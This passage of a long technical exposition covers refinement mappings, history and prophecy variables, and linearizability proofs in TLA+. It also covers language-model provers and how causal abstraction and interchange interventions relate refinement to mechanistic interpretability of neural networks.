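If S2 is internally continuous, quiescence is always preserved, so preservation of quiescence is a weaker condition than internal continuity. But the example with the hidden bit still violates the weaker condition. S1 is allowed to stop at any point in an endless count, while the matching behavior of S2, with b = f, is never allowed to stop. A different choice of R can't fix this, because refinement mappings, history variables, eternity variables and any combination of them all preserve quiescence.

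Hesselink's *Universal extensions to simulate specifications* (2008) removes this last condition. It also shows that the extension of S1 need not depend on S2, so one extended system works for every specification that S1 implements.

### Prophecy constants

Lamport and Merz obtain the same power from a rule of ordinary logic. Their formulas may contain constant parameters, such as the number of processes, whose values stay the same throughout a behavior. Suppose every behavior of S1 satisfies a condition T(n) for at least one value of n. Then to prove that S1 implements S2, it is enough to prove, for an arbitrary fixed n, that S2 allows every behavior of S1 that satisfies T(n). They call such an n a prophecy constant.

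They apply the rule to the unbounded countdown, for which no combination of Abadi and Lamport's variables gives a mapping. Let x be the visible count and y the hidden countdown in S2. Since L1 requires x to stop eventually, every behavior of S1 has some natural number n that x never exceeds. Let T(n) require that x ≤ n at all times, fix n, and map y to n − x:

- At the start, x = 0, so y = n, which is a natural number.
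- If x rises to x + 1, then n − x falls by 1. Before the step, n − x was positive, because x + 1 is still at most n.
- If x stays the same, so does n − x.

The value of n doesn't have to be exact. If the count stops at 3 and n is 5, then y stops at 2, and S2 may halt there.

P6 does not apply to a prophecy constant, which can have infinitely many values, each with its own mapping. The rule instead requires a proof that every behavior of S1 has a suitable n. That proof is easy here because a count that rises by 1 at a time and eventually stops has an upper bound, although Abadi and Lamport feared that a requirement of this kind would be as hard to prove as the original claim.

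A prophecy constant also works for the hidden bit. The constant is t for behaviors that stop and f for behaviors that never stop, and the mapping sets b to the constant. The eternity variable of 2005 could not do this, because R relates m to one state at a time. T can restrict the whole behavior, so when the constant is f, it can exclude a run that stops.

### A constant that holds an entire behavior

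For the general proof, Lamport and Merz make the constant as informative as possible:

1. If S1 may halt, add a variable that keeps changing forever, so that the extended system never halts. This removes the need for Hesselink's condition on quiescence.
2. Add a history variable h that starts at 1 and counts steps.
3. Let the constant σ be an entire behavior of S1, and require the state of S1 at step h to be the hth state of σ. Every behavior of S1 meets this requirement for one value of σ, namely itself.
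4. For each σ, choose a behavior τ of S2 that looks the same to an observer. One exists because S1 implements S2.
5. Add stuttering steps where needed, so that the visible changes in σ and τ happen at the same positions.
6. Map the state of S1 at step h to the state of S2 at the corresponding position in τ.

The mapped run is τ itself, so it starts correctly, takes only steps that S2 allows and satisfies L2. The proof assumes only a language, such as TLA+, that is expressive enough to define the variables and write the proof. It does not require S1 to be machine closed, or S2 to have finite invisible nondeterminism or be internally continuous.

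For the countdown, suppose σ is the run that counts to 2 and stops, and τ is the run of S2 that starts with y = 2. The mapping then works like a lookup table:

| h | x in σ | State of S2 read from τ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | x = 0, y = 2 |
| 2 | 1 | x = 1, y = 1 |
| 3 | 2 | x = 2, y = 0 |
| 4 and later | 2 | x = 2, y = 0 |

The formula n − x gives the same values of y and also explains them, since y is the number of steps left before the limit. Anyone can check the formula on one arbitrary step without knowing the rest of the run. The lookup table is correct only because step 4 chose a matching τ for every σ, and the claim that S1 implements S2 is that such a τ always exists. The general mapping therefore adds no evidence for that claim beyond the whole-behavior proof it already contains.

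Lamport and Merz therefore say that their construction defeats the purpose of refinement mappings. They add that a model checker, a program that searches a system's reachable states for errors, would have to handle impossibly complex states. Hesselink agrees that recording the whole run is excessive in practice and recommends history variables that keep only the relevant parts, as in the example with repeated climbs. So the criticism applies to the general construction, but not to every eternity variable or prophecy constant.

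### Changing what counts as an implementation

In 1993, Engelhardt and de Roever published a more limited extension of Abadi and Lamport's method. It can sometimes handle an S2 that is not fin or not internally continuous. They used it to complete a correctness proof for communication between processes that migrate around a network.

Manolios's *A Compositional Theory of Refinement for Branching Time* avoids the conditions by using a stricter definition of implementation. This definition compares complete behaviors, as the ordinary one does, and also the choices that remain open along the way. Each state of S1 needs a related state of S2 from which S2 can match everything S1 might do next.

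Under this definition, a map always exists without added variables, but it doesn't have to satisfy R3. For the one-bit display and the three-bit clock, the map can send 0 to any even clock value and 1 to any odd one. A separate relation between states matches the steps by linking each displayed bit to all four clock values that end in it. For finite systems, a computer can check such a relation in polynomial time, whereas comparing sets of behaviors is PSPACE-complete, or as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

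The stricter definition rejects some implementations that the ordinary one accepts, such as the display of ten arbitrary digits, where S2 chooses the digits before S1 does. To cover such cases, Manolios adds to S1 an oracle variable that records in advance every choice along an infinite run, so the state again contains the whole behavior, as it did with the constant σ.

Manolios also lets a map change what an observer sees, which Abadi and Lamport's R1 forbids. This helped in verifying processors, where the map sometimes had to alter the program counter, which records the location of the current instruction. But it also allows a map from a system that lists the natural numbers to one that lists the primes, by sending each number i to the ith prime. The first system counts as an implementation of the second, even though only the map computes the primes. Manolios therefore recommends simple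 maps whose meaning is easy to inspect, such as those that only hide some of the implementation's variables.

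## How are prophecy variables used to verify real algorithms?

The prophecy variables of 1988 were hard to use because condition P4′ requires the proof writer to reason backward from the future. Lamport and Merz say that defining the right one was a challenge even in simple examples, and that they never managed it for a realistic one. They replaced these variables with a new kind that predicts which of several actions the system will take next, so the proof writer can reason forward from the present.

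### Predicting the next action

An action is a set of possible steps, such as all the steps that send a particular message. Suppose S1 has an action Aᵢ for each i in some set P, and we want a variable p to predict which of these actions comes next. We add p to S1 in three steps:

1. Let p start as any member of P.
2. Allow an Aᵢ step only when p = i, and let that step set p to any member of P.
3. Let every other action leave p unchanged.

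The averaging system gives a small example. Let S2 be the version that stores a count and a sum, with "in" as an internal variable, so an observer sees only the averages in "out". Let S1 be the same system plus an undo action that discards an input by setting "in" back to "ready" and changing nothing else. An observer can't tell when S1 receives an input and discards it, so S1 implements S2.

When the number 5 arrives in S1, a mapping has to determine whether S2 has received it. If S2 has received it and S1 then discards it, S2 has no matching step, because S2 must turn every input into an output. If S2 hasn't received it and S1 then outputs a new average, S2 has nothing to add to its sum. A history variable can't help, because it records only the past, which is the same whether S1 later discards the 5 or outputs a new average.

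We therefore let P contain the two values "do" and "undo", which predict whether the next output or undo step will be an output or an undo. The mapping sets S2's "in" to "ready" whenever p is "undo", and otherwise copies "in" from S1. It copies the count and the sum unchanged. In the following run, S1 discards the second of three inputs:

| Step of S1 | in (S1) | p | in (S2) | out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
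| start | ready | do | ready | 0 |
| input | 3 | do | 3 | 0 |
| output | ready | undo | ready | 3 |
| input | 5 | undo | ready | 3 |
| undo | ready | do | ready | 3 |
| input | −2 | do | −2 | 3 |
| output | ready | do | ready | 1/2 |

The mapping turns the arrival and removal of 5 into two stuttering steps. (A stuttering variable would also work here, as Lamport and Merz point out. It could add a step just before each output, in which S2 receives the input. This is possible only because the inputs are invisible, and they see no reason to expect it to work in realistic examples.)

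Adding p rules out no visible behavior. For any behavior of S1, we can set p at each point to whichever of the two actions comes next, or to any value if neither happens again. Every behavior, finite or infinite, therefore has a correct series of predictions. The argument doesn't need König's lemma, so P may be infinite.

### Several predictions at once

Suppose S1 keeps a queue of inputs and may either process or discard the one at the front. Then p becomes a list with one prediction for each waiting input. Adding an input to the queue appends a prediction to p, and processing or discarding an input removes the first prediction. The mapping keeps only the inputs marked "do". If the queue in S1 is ⟨3, 2, 1, 4, 7⟩ and p is ⟨do, undo, undo, do, undo⟩, the queue in S2 is ⟨3, 4⟩.

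If S1 can take its waiting inputs in any order, p is instead a function that assigns a prediction to each waiting input, and the mapping again keeps the inputs marked "do". Predictions can form any data structure, even an infinite one, if they follow two main rules. An action that makes a prediction must be able to predict any member of P, and an action that fulfills a prediction must remove it. Lamport adds that two active predictions must not concern the same choice.

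The list version also handles the earlier example of displaying ten arbitrary values when those values can be any integers, because its initial value can be any list of ten integers. P6 rules out this case for the older kind of prophecy variable.

As with the older kind of prophecy variable, wrong predictions do no harm, even if they can't come true. Lamport and Merz take an extreme case, a counter x that goes up by one at each step. They add a variable p that is either "go", which predicts that the next step will raise x, or "stop", which predicts an action that can never happen. Once p is "stop", the counter can only stutter. But the original counter was also allowed to halt, so this adds no new visible behavior. If a supplementary property requires x to keep rising, it excludes the runs in which p becomes "stop". Lamport and Merz say in their 2020 draft that readers who find this confusing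 are thinking of a specification as a rule for generating behaviors, when it is only a condition that a behavior either meets or doesn't.

### Linearizability

Realistic examples often involve an object that several processes share, such as a queue or a block of memory. Herlihy and Wing (1990) introduced the usual standard of correctness for such objects, linearizability, which requires each operation to appear to happen at a single moment between its start and end.

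A state machine for a linearizable object performs each operation in three steps. A Begin step records the call, a Do step reads or changes the object, and an End step returns the result. An observer sees only Begin and End. If one operation ends before another begins, its Do step must come first. If the operations overlap, their Do steps can come in either order. For example, if two processes add X and Y to a queue at overlapping times, later removals may return either X or Y first.

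For every state of the algorithm, a refinement mapping to such a specification must determine which Do steps have already happened. In some algorithms, this depends on what the processes do next.

### Reading a whole memory at one moment

In 1993, Yehuda Afek and colleagues published an algorithm for taking a snapshot of shared memory. The memory is an array of registers, one for each writer process. A reader process must return the values that all the registers held at a single moment, but it can read only one register at a time.

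Lamport and Merz verify a simplified version. Each writer stores its value with a count of its writes. A reader scans all the registers repeatedly until two consecutive passes give the same result, which it returns. This reader might never finish. The full algorithm, which guarantees that reads finish, can be verified in the same way.

Suppose there are two writers and one reader, and both registers contain "old". The reader finds "old" in both registers on its first pass, and finds "old" again in register 1 on its second. Writer 1 then writes "new" to register 1 and finishes. The reader still has to read register 2, and the run can continue in two ways:

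- The reader finds "old" in register 2. Its two passes agree, so it returns (old, old). The read must have taken effect before writer 1's write.
- Writer 2 writes "new" to register 2 before the reader gets there. The passes disagree, so the reader keeps going. It finds "new" in both registers on its third and fourth passes and returns (new, new). The read must have taken effect after both writes.

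When writer 1 finishes, its Do step has already happened. In the first continuation, the reader's Do step must have happened before writer 1's. In the second, the reader's Do step can't have happened yet, because it has to follow a write that hasn't begun. Both continuations start from the same state with the same past, so no mapping can be right for both, even with a history variable.

### Confining prophecy to one step of the proof

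Lamport and Merz write an intermediate specification instead of adding a prophecy variable to the algorithm itself. This specification allows the same visible behaviors as the linearizable one but doesn't fix the result of a read until the read ends. The reader's Begin step starts a list containing the memory's current contents, and each write appends the new contents to the list of every read in progress. The reader's End step can return any entry in its list, and reads have no Do step.

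The proof that the algorithm implements this intermediate specification needs only a history variable, which holds the lists. It also needs an invariant implying that the reader's result is always in its list. This is true because each write changes the number stored in its register. If two consecutive passes find the same number in a register, no one wrote to that register between the readings. At the moment between the passes, all the registers therefore held the values the reader returns.

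The proof that the intermediate specification implements the linearizable one needs a prophecy variable and a stuttering variable. When a read begins, the prophecy variable p is set to an arbitrary positive integer that predicts which entry in the list the read will return. If p is 1, the mapping places the read's Do step immediately after its Begin step. If p is larger, it places the Do step immediately after the (p − 1)th write since the read began.

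The stuttering variable adds the steps that the mapping turns into these Do steps. It adds one step after a Begin step if p is 1. After each write, it adds one step for every read whose predicted entry that write just put in the list.

In the example, the list starts as (old, old), and writer 1 adds (new, old). In the second continuation, writer 2 also writes, adding a third entry, (new, new). The correct prediction is therefore 1 in the first continuation and 3 in the second. If p is 50 and the list never reaches 50 entries, the read never returns, which the safety specification permits.

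### The Herlihy–Wing queue

Herlihy and Wing's queue has the same structure. It stores items in an endless array and uses a counter to mark the next free slot. To add an item, a process claims a slot by increasing the counter, then stores the item there in a separate step. To remove an item, a process goes through the slots from the beginning, takes the first item it finds, and leaves the slot empty. If it finds nothing, it starts again.

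The blog post *Linearizability! Refinement! Prophecy!* works through a state in which every mapping fails. Process 1 has claimed the first slot for A but hasn't stored A yet. Process 2 has claimed the second slot, stored B there and finished. Process 3 has begun to remove an item. If process 1 stores A now, process 3 will find A first. If process 3 passes the first slot while it is still empty, it will return B. The mapping can give S2's queue three possible values in this state:

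- ⟨B⟩ fails if process 3 returns A, because S2 can add A only behind B.
- ⟨A, B⟩ fails if process 3 returns B, because B is not at the front.
- ⟨B, A⟩ fails if process 3 returns A, because A is not at the front.

The queue can't be empty in S2, since process 2 has finished adding B.

Lamport again uses an intermediate specification, which replaces the queue with a partially ordered set. One item precedes another only if the operation that added it ended before the operation that added the other began. A process may remove any item with no earlier item still waiting. In the example, A and B are unordered, so either may come out first. The mapping that shows the Herlihy–Wing algorithm implements this specification needs no prophecy variable.

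Showing that the partially ordered set implements the ordinary queue requires a prophecy variable, p. It lists guesses about the order in which items will be removed, and it grows by one guess each time a process starts adding an item. A guess can be any item, even one that no process has added. A process may remove only the item at the front of p, so nearly all sequences of guesses eventually prevent further removals.

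A history variable keeps the items in the order the mapping will place them in S2's queue. The variable follows the guesses as long as they can come true. If processes add A, B and C at overlapping times and the guesses are C, A, B, the mapped queue ends as ⟨C, A, B⟩. If the guesses are Q, W, E, which no process has added, the variable lists the items in the order their add operations end. S2 can add only one item at a time, so a stuttering variable supplies the missing Do steps.

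The new variables make the proof possible, but the mapping still isn't obvious. Lamport writes that defining this history variable correctly took a lot of thought, and that writing the definition in precise mathematics took several tries, with a model checker exposing the mistakes.

It is easier to add a prophecy variable to the intermediate specification than to the algorithm, because the specification is simpler. The resulting proof also applies to every algorithm that implements the same intermediate specification. Lamport and Merz add that this specification may be the better guide for programmers. Users find it easier to think of a queue as having one definite order, but someone building a queue should know that a partial order is enough.

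### Prophecy in program logics and compilers

These proofs concern algorithms written as mathematical formulas. Other researchers have added prophecy variables to logics for reasoning about program code. In 2020, Ralf Jung and colleagues added them to separation logic, which lets a proof treat separate parts of a program's memory independently.

According to Lamport and Merz, much of the work on verifying code follows a pattern in which a "havoc" statement gives the prophecy variable an arbitrary value and a later "assume" statement abandons the execution if that value was wrong. This also allows forward reasoning, but it predicts the future value of a variable rather than a future action, which makes structured sets of predictions harder to express. They also object that methods tied to a programming language restrict mappings to the structure of the program. For example, they think such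 methods can't prove that two-process and N-process versions of the same simple algorithm are equivalent. Lamport and Merz are comparing these methods with their own, but they accept that verifying actual code is important because code is what computers run.

Prophecy also helps with automated proofs. An invariant often has to state that an object with some property exists, which makes the invariant harder to find and check. Frenkel and colleagues introduce a prophecy witness, which is a name for such an object that later proof steps can use directly. They show that a witness is sound exactly when an auxiliary system satisfies a safety property, so a tool that proves safety can also check the witness. For some versions of the Paxos protocol, prophecy witnesses removed all alternation between "for every" and "there exists" from the proof, leaving only "for every". These simpler formulas give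 an automatic search fewer candidates to consider.

A compiler can sometimes compute a prophecy instead of guessing it. In the Nexis compiler, a prophecy variable predicts which program variables hold values that later instructions may use. Nexis can find these variables by working backward through the program's text, because the text contains every path execution could take. Nexis also generates a proof that the predictions never block a step of the original program. *Program Analysis with Prophecy and History Variables in the Nexis Compiler* uses such prophecy variables to prove that two standard optimizations are correct and optimal. One moves an assignment closer to where the program uses the assigned value, and deletes the assignment on paths that never use that value. The method covers only predictions that are finite sets of items from the program, and a person has to write the constraints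 that define them. *Prophecy Variables, Program Analysis, Binding Times, and Staged Compilation* (2026) describes how BuildIt, a system that runs programs in stages to generate code, handles prophecy variables by re-executing the program.

### Language models and refinement proofs

A language model can search for a mapping, an invariant or an auxiliary variable relatively safely, because a proof checker rejects the proof if the model's suggestion doesn't work. However, most published success rates measure how often a model proves a theorem that people have already stated.

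Two papers test AI provers on theorems about seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked correctness proof. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026), AutoReal-Prover proved 341 of 660 theorems (51.67%) with up to 256 attempts at each. The rate was already 46.36% after 64 attempts and 50.00% after 128, so the later attempts added little. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) reports a rate of 70.0% for a specially trained model combined with tree search and conventional automated provers. Small models without that training proved almost nothing. The two rates aren't directly comparable because the papers used different sets of theorems.

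Results for TLA+ are similar in kind. *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation* (2025) has a language model break each theorem into smaller claims and leaves the rest of the proof to conventional software. This approach consistently proved more theorems than the baselines. It failed when the model made syntax errors or broke a theorem down incorrectly, or when the TLA+ prover couldn't verify smaller claims that were correct.

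*TLA-Verus* (2026) uses agents to prove safety and liveness properties of TLA+ specifications translated for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. It compares an algorithmic translation with a language model's on 500 pairs of specifications and properties, and finds that the model's translation costs 19% more to prove. The agents had already proved all 500 pairs using the algorithmic translation, so the comparison doesn't measure how often they succeed.

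*Event-B Agent* (2026) comes closer to the search for a mapping, because its agent constructs the models as well as the proofs. In Event-B, a developer starts with a simple model and adds detail in steps, proving that each model refines the one before. The agent plans these steps and repairs models that fail. The evaluation includes the share of required refinement conditions that the software proves. The results suggest that planning the refinement matters more as systems become more complex.

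*Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor against an In-Order Weak-Memory ISA* (2026) gives a large refinement proof that a multiprocessor that executes instructions out of order, with any number of cores, implements a specification that executes them in order. Claude and Codex agents wrote most of the proof scripts. The stronger models planned and coordinated the work, and the cheaper ones carried it out.

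The agents could freely change invariants and supporting lemmas, because these don't affect the final theorem. They needed human approval to change the hardware design or the specifications, because that would change what the proof establishes. The agents noticed that the specification of the out-of-order core was imprecise. They gave examples in which it allowed behaviors that the in-order specification forbids, and correctly proposed making one more internal event, the issuing of an instruction, visible in the specification.

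## What must a map from a neural network to an algorithm preserve?

In the verification problems described so far, somebody knows how S1 works and wants to prove that its visible behavior is correct. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, have nearly the opposite problem. They can easily test whether a network's outputs are correct, but they don't know which algorithm produces them. They also look for a map from the states of a detailed system to the states of a simpler one, but the conditions on a refinement mapping are too weak for their purpose. (This comparison is reasoning from the definitions on both sides, not a finding of the works it draws on.)

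### The forward pass as a state machine

A neural network takes a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list, whose entries are the activations of that layer's neurons. A typical layer multiplies the previous list by a fixed matrix of weights and then applies ReLU, which replaces every negative result with 0. A complete run from input to output is called a forward pass.

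A forward pass is a run of a state machine in which each step applies one layer. A state consists of the number k of layers completed and the current activations a. The only step from (k, a) leads to (k + 1, fₖ(a)), where fₖ is the next layer's function. In Lynch and Vaandrager's terms, receiving the input and giving the answer are external actions. The last layer gives the answer, so its step is external, and the steps of the earlier layers are internal.

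The hierarchical equality task is a common test case. The input is four objects, x1 to x4, and the question is whether (x1 = x2) has the same truth value as (x3 = x4). The answer is yes for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but no for A, B, C, C. Psychologists have long used versions of this task to test abstract reasoning in children and animals, as Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

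The obvious algorithm computes v1 = (x1 = x2) and v2 = (x3 = x4), then answers yes if v1 and v2 are equal. Another algorithm computes only v1 and does everything else in its final step. A third just copies x1 and leaves all the comparisons to the final step. All three always give the right answer, so we can't tell from a network's outputs which of them it uses, if any.

### An algorithm that stays idle until the answer

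Let S1 be any network that solves the task, and let S2 be the algorithm that receives the input, computes v1, computes v2 and gives the answer. We can build a refinement from S1 to S2 without looking at a single activation:

1. Add to S1 a history variable x that records the input.
2. From the moment the input arrives until the last layer, map every state of the network to the state in which S2 has received x and computed nothing. The earlier layers then match no steps of S2.
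3. Match the network's last step with S2's whole computation, and map the network's final state to the state in which S2 ends on input x.

The two answers agree because both systems are correct. The same construction maps every network that computes the right function to every algorithm that computes it. A network that had memorized a table of answers would get the same map as one that compares the two pairs, so the map gives no information about what happens inside the network.

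The last step of this construction relies on Lynch and Vaandrager's rule that one step of S1 may match several steps of S2. Under Abadi and Lamport's condition R3, we would first have to add steps with a stuttering variable. But banning such matches wouldn't solve the problem. A three-layer network takes as many steps as S2, so we could map its first layer to the computation of v1 and its second to that of v2, or the other way round, working out both values from the recorded input. We therefore can't learn from refinement in which layer the network compares x1 with x2, or whether it ever does.

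We have this freedom because S2 has hidden steps. After S2 receives its input, it may have computed neither value, only v1, or both, and an observer can't tell which. S2 is therefore not deterministic in Lynch and Vaandrager's sense, even though it makes no choices. Their guarantee that a history variable is enough for a deterministic S2 doesn't apply, but a history variable is still enough here because all of these hidden states lead to the same answer.

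Refinement mappings are meant to prove claims about visible behavior, so this is not a flaw in them. But an interpretability researcher, unlike a customer who receives a circuit sealed in epoxy, has reason to care which circuit it is.

Philosophers faced a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to carry out a computation. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, early accounts required only a map under which the system's changes of state reproduce the steps of the computation. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that such loose conditions trivialize the claim that a system carries out a computation. David Chalmers responded by requiring separate parts of the system to correspond to separate parts of the computation, with matching causal relations among them.

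### Replacing part of a run

Causal abstraction makes a similar demand precise. The algorithm must predict what the network does on ordinary inputs, and also what it does after someone changes its internal state. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, express this as an equation. Let i be an intervention on the network, ω(i) the corresponding intervention on the algorithm, and τ the function that translates network states into algorithm states. Then, for every intervention i that has a counterpart,

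τ(result of running the network under i) = result of running the algorithm under ω(i).

R3 requires a similar agreement, but only for ordinary steps.

The usual intervention is the interchange intervention, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the network on the source and save part of its activations. Then we run it on the base, replace the same part with the saved values, and run the remaining layers. In the algorithm, we likewise replace one variable's value on the base with its value on the source. The network and the algorithm should then give the same answer.

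For example, Geiger, Harding and Icard built a small network by hand that solves the hierarchical equality task when every object is 0 or 1. Its first layer has four neurons, which compute x1 − x2, x2 − x1, x3 − x4 and x4 − x3, with negative results replaced by 0. The first two activations are equal exactly when x1 = x2, so they correspond to v1. The other two correspond to v2.

Let d1 be the sum of the first two activations and d2 the sum of the other two. The remaining layers compute |d1 − d2| − 0.99d1 − 0.99d2, again replacing a negative result with 0. An output of 0 means yes, and a positive output means no. In the last row below, the first two activations come from the source:

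| Run | First-layer activations | Output | Network's answer | v1, v2 | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no | false, true | no |
| base: 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | true, false | no |
| base after the intervention | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | yes | false, false | yes |

The intervention changes both answers from no to yes, as causal abstraction requires. The map with the idle algorithm fails this test because the history variable still holds the base input 0, 0, 0, 1 after the intervention. The map therefore sends the altered state to the state in which S2 has received that input and computed nothing. From there S2 answers no, but the network answers yes.

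No ordinary run of the network combines these activations with this recorded input. A refinement proof doesn't have to cover the combination, because it can use the invariant that the activations are always the ones the recorded input produces. The proof for the running average used an invariant in the same way. An interchange intervention breaks the invariant, so it can reveal that a map is correct only on ordinary runs.

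With a finite set of inputs, one can check every intervention. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues did this for a larger hand-built network that compares three shapes. The network has 81 possible inputs, which give 6,561 pairs of base and source inputs. If v1 and v2 take their values from two different sources, there are 531,441 combinations.

### When a variable is spread over several neurons

In the hand-built network, each variable of the algorithm has its own neurons. Trained networks often spread a variable over many neurons, which also carry other information. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. Its two hidden neurons hold the pair (p, q) rotated by 20 degrees. The network adds their activations, subtracts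 1.8, and outputs true if the result is positive, which is correct for all four inputs.

Suppose we guess that the first neuron stands for p. On the base input (0, 1), the activations are about −0.34 and 0.94. On the source input (1, 1), they are about 0.60 and 1.28. Replacing the base value of p with its source value should change the answer from false to true. But if we replace the first neuron's −0.34 with 0.60, the result is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which still means false.

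The guess about the neuron was wrong, but the network does represent p. If we undo the rotation, the two coordinates are p and q. Replacing the first coordinate now gives (1, 1), and rotating this back gives activations of 0.60 and 1.28. The result is about 0.08, which means true.

The function that re-expresses the activations is what Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call an alignment map. It must be invertible, so that we can return to the network's own activations after the replacement. Write φ for the alignment map, h_b and h_s for the activations on the base and the source, and D for the operation that keeps the coordinates assigned to one variable and sets the rest to 0. The new activations are then

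φ⁻¹( φ(h_b) − Dφ(h_b) + Dφ(h_s) ).

Geiger, Wu and colleagues find φ with distributed alignment search. This method keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts a rotation step by step until the network's answers after interchange interventions match the algorithm's as often as possible. The restriction to rotations matters because Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, any network can be mapped to any algorithm if the alignment map is unrestricted.

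Agreement is rarely perfect, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of tested interventions after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. If the base and the source are the same input, the intervention changes nothing, and IIA is the network's ordinary accuracy. A network that solves the task would score 100% on such tests for every correct algorithm, so only tests with different inputs can distinguish between them.

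Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a three-layer network that solved the hierarchical equality task perfectly, then searched each layer for the variables of each algorithm. With 16 neurons per layer and eight rotated coordinates for each variable, they obtained these values of IIA:

| Variables of the algorithm | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 and v2 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| v1 only | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
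| copy of x1 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Each value is the best of three searches, measured on the data used to find the rotation. Guessing would give about 0.50. A refinement exists for all three algorithms and may place their variables in any layer, but the interventions favor the first two algorithms and the first layer. The first two algorithms don't contradict each other, since a network that computes both equalities also computes v1. The rotation was also necessary, since IIA in the first layer was at most 0.73 when the search for v1 and v2 could use only groups of individual neurons.

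IIA can be high before the network has computed the variable. Suppose a layer only copies the four objects, and we assign the copies of x1 and x2 to v1. If we replace both copies with those from the source input, a correct network will answer as if v1 had its source value. IIA is therefore 100%, even though the layer hasn't compared any objects.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested for this by searching for x1 inside the part of the first layer that they had matched to v1. IIA was only 0.51, which suggests that this part holds the result of the comparison rather than the objects. A similar test on BERT, a language model, had the opposite result. They had matched part of the model, with 100% IIA, to whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". This part split almost perfectly into representations of the two words, with IIA of up to 0.98. The model had stored both words there,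 but apparently hadn't yet computed the relation between them.

### Altered states that no input produces

The failed replacement in the "p and q" network left the activations at 0.60 and 0.94. Each number occurs on some input, but none of the four inputs produces both together. A refinement proof could ignore this state because it is unreachable, but here it counts as evidence against assigning p to the first neuron. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues translate a part of the network only when some input gives that part its current value. This rule still allows combinations of values that no single input produces.

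In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show that such combinations are hard to avoid. Suppose the ordinary states of two neurons fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first coordinate from the disc's rightmost point and the second from its topmost point gives a point at distance r√2 from the center, outside the disc. The same problem arises for nearly every shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes. In their experiments with three common intervention methods, including distributed alignment search, the altered states differed measurably from ordinary ones.

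These differences are harmless for claims about a network's overall computation if the later layers ignore them. They can be harmful if they activate a pathway that the network doesn't use in ordinary runs, because the network may then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that an altered state's distance from ordinary states can't distinguish the two cases, since both harmless and harmful differences increase that distance.

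Interchange interventions therefore assume that a network in an altered state works as it does in ordinary runs. Refinement proofs don't need this assumption. Grant and colleagues try to make it safer by penalizing altered states far from ordinary ones while searching for an alignment map. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty brought altered states closer to ordinary ones without making the interventions less accurate.

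## What would a history variable mean in a search of neural network activations?

In a refinement proof, a history variable supplies a value that S2 still holds and S1 has discarded. The same mismatch can arise between an algorithm and a network. Suppose the algorithm for the equality task still holds v1, the result of comparing x1 with x2, but a researcher can't find v1 in some layer of the network. Adding a record of v1 would complete the map, but the record would be the researcher's addition and not part of the network. So the researcher should first check whether the network has really lost v1.

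### Where the value might be

There are three possibilities:

- The value is in the activations under study, perhaps in a form that the search missed.
- The value is at an earlier layer or another position in the text, where the network can still use it.
- The value is nowhere in the network, and only the researcher's record contains it.

A researcher needs a true history variable only for a value that is nowhere in the network. If the value is somewhere in the network, the researcher needs a better alignment map or has to count more of the network as part of its state.

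How easily a network loses a value depends on its design. Most current language models are transformers, which divide text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a list of activations for every token at every layer. Each layer adds its results to these lists instead of replacing them, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares this to a program in which each step sets new variables and can read all the variables set by earlier steps. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that attention, the operation that moves information between token positions, also uses the residual stream.

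A later layer can still erase a value from the residual stream by adding its exact negative. The value may remain usable even then, because a model that generates text one token at a time stores numbers computed from each layer's activations at all earlier positions. When a new token reaches the second layer, attention can use what the first layer produced for earlier tokens, even if later layers have since erased it.

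For example, suppose the objects x1 to x4 arrive as four tokens. The first layer could compute v1 at the position of x2, and the third layer could cancel it there. A search of the third layer would find nothing, but the second layer could still copy v1 from x2's position to x4's. If we count the stored numbers as part of the network's state, the map needs no added variable.

A recurrent network reads one item at a time and updates a state of fixed size. Once an update removes a value, the network cannot get it back. One that computes running averages might keep only a count and a sum. Mapping it to an algorithm that holds the whole list of inputs would then require a true history variable.

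A recurrent network must lose some information about long texts because its state has a fixed size. A state of 1,000 numbers with 16 bits each has at most 2^16,000 possible values. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more texts of 950 tokens than states, so some of these texts must end in the same state. A transformer's stored activations avoid this limit because they grow with the text.

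### A layer that keeps only the answer

The small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand for the equality task discards values. Its first layer produces the same activations for the inputs 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0, 1, so x1 can't be recovered from them. The final output is only the answer y, so v1 and v2 can't be recovered from it either.

Suppose the algorithm never clears its variables, so it still holds v1 and v2 when it gives its answer. A map from the network's output would have to compute both from y. But the answer is yes both when v1 and v2 are true and when they are both false, so no function can recover them from y, just as no function could recover the state of the three-bit clock from its lowest bit.

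Now let h record v1 when the first layer computes it. Writing "true" for yes and "false" for no, we can set v1 = h and v2 = (h = y):

| y | h | v1 | v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | false |
| false | true | true | false |
| false | false | false | true |

The map is now correct for every ordinary run, and h meets all the conditions on a history variable, so a refinement proof could use it. But the map can fail when we intervene.

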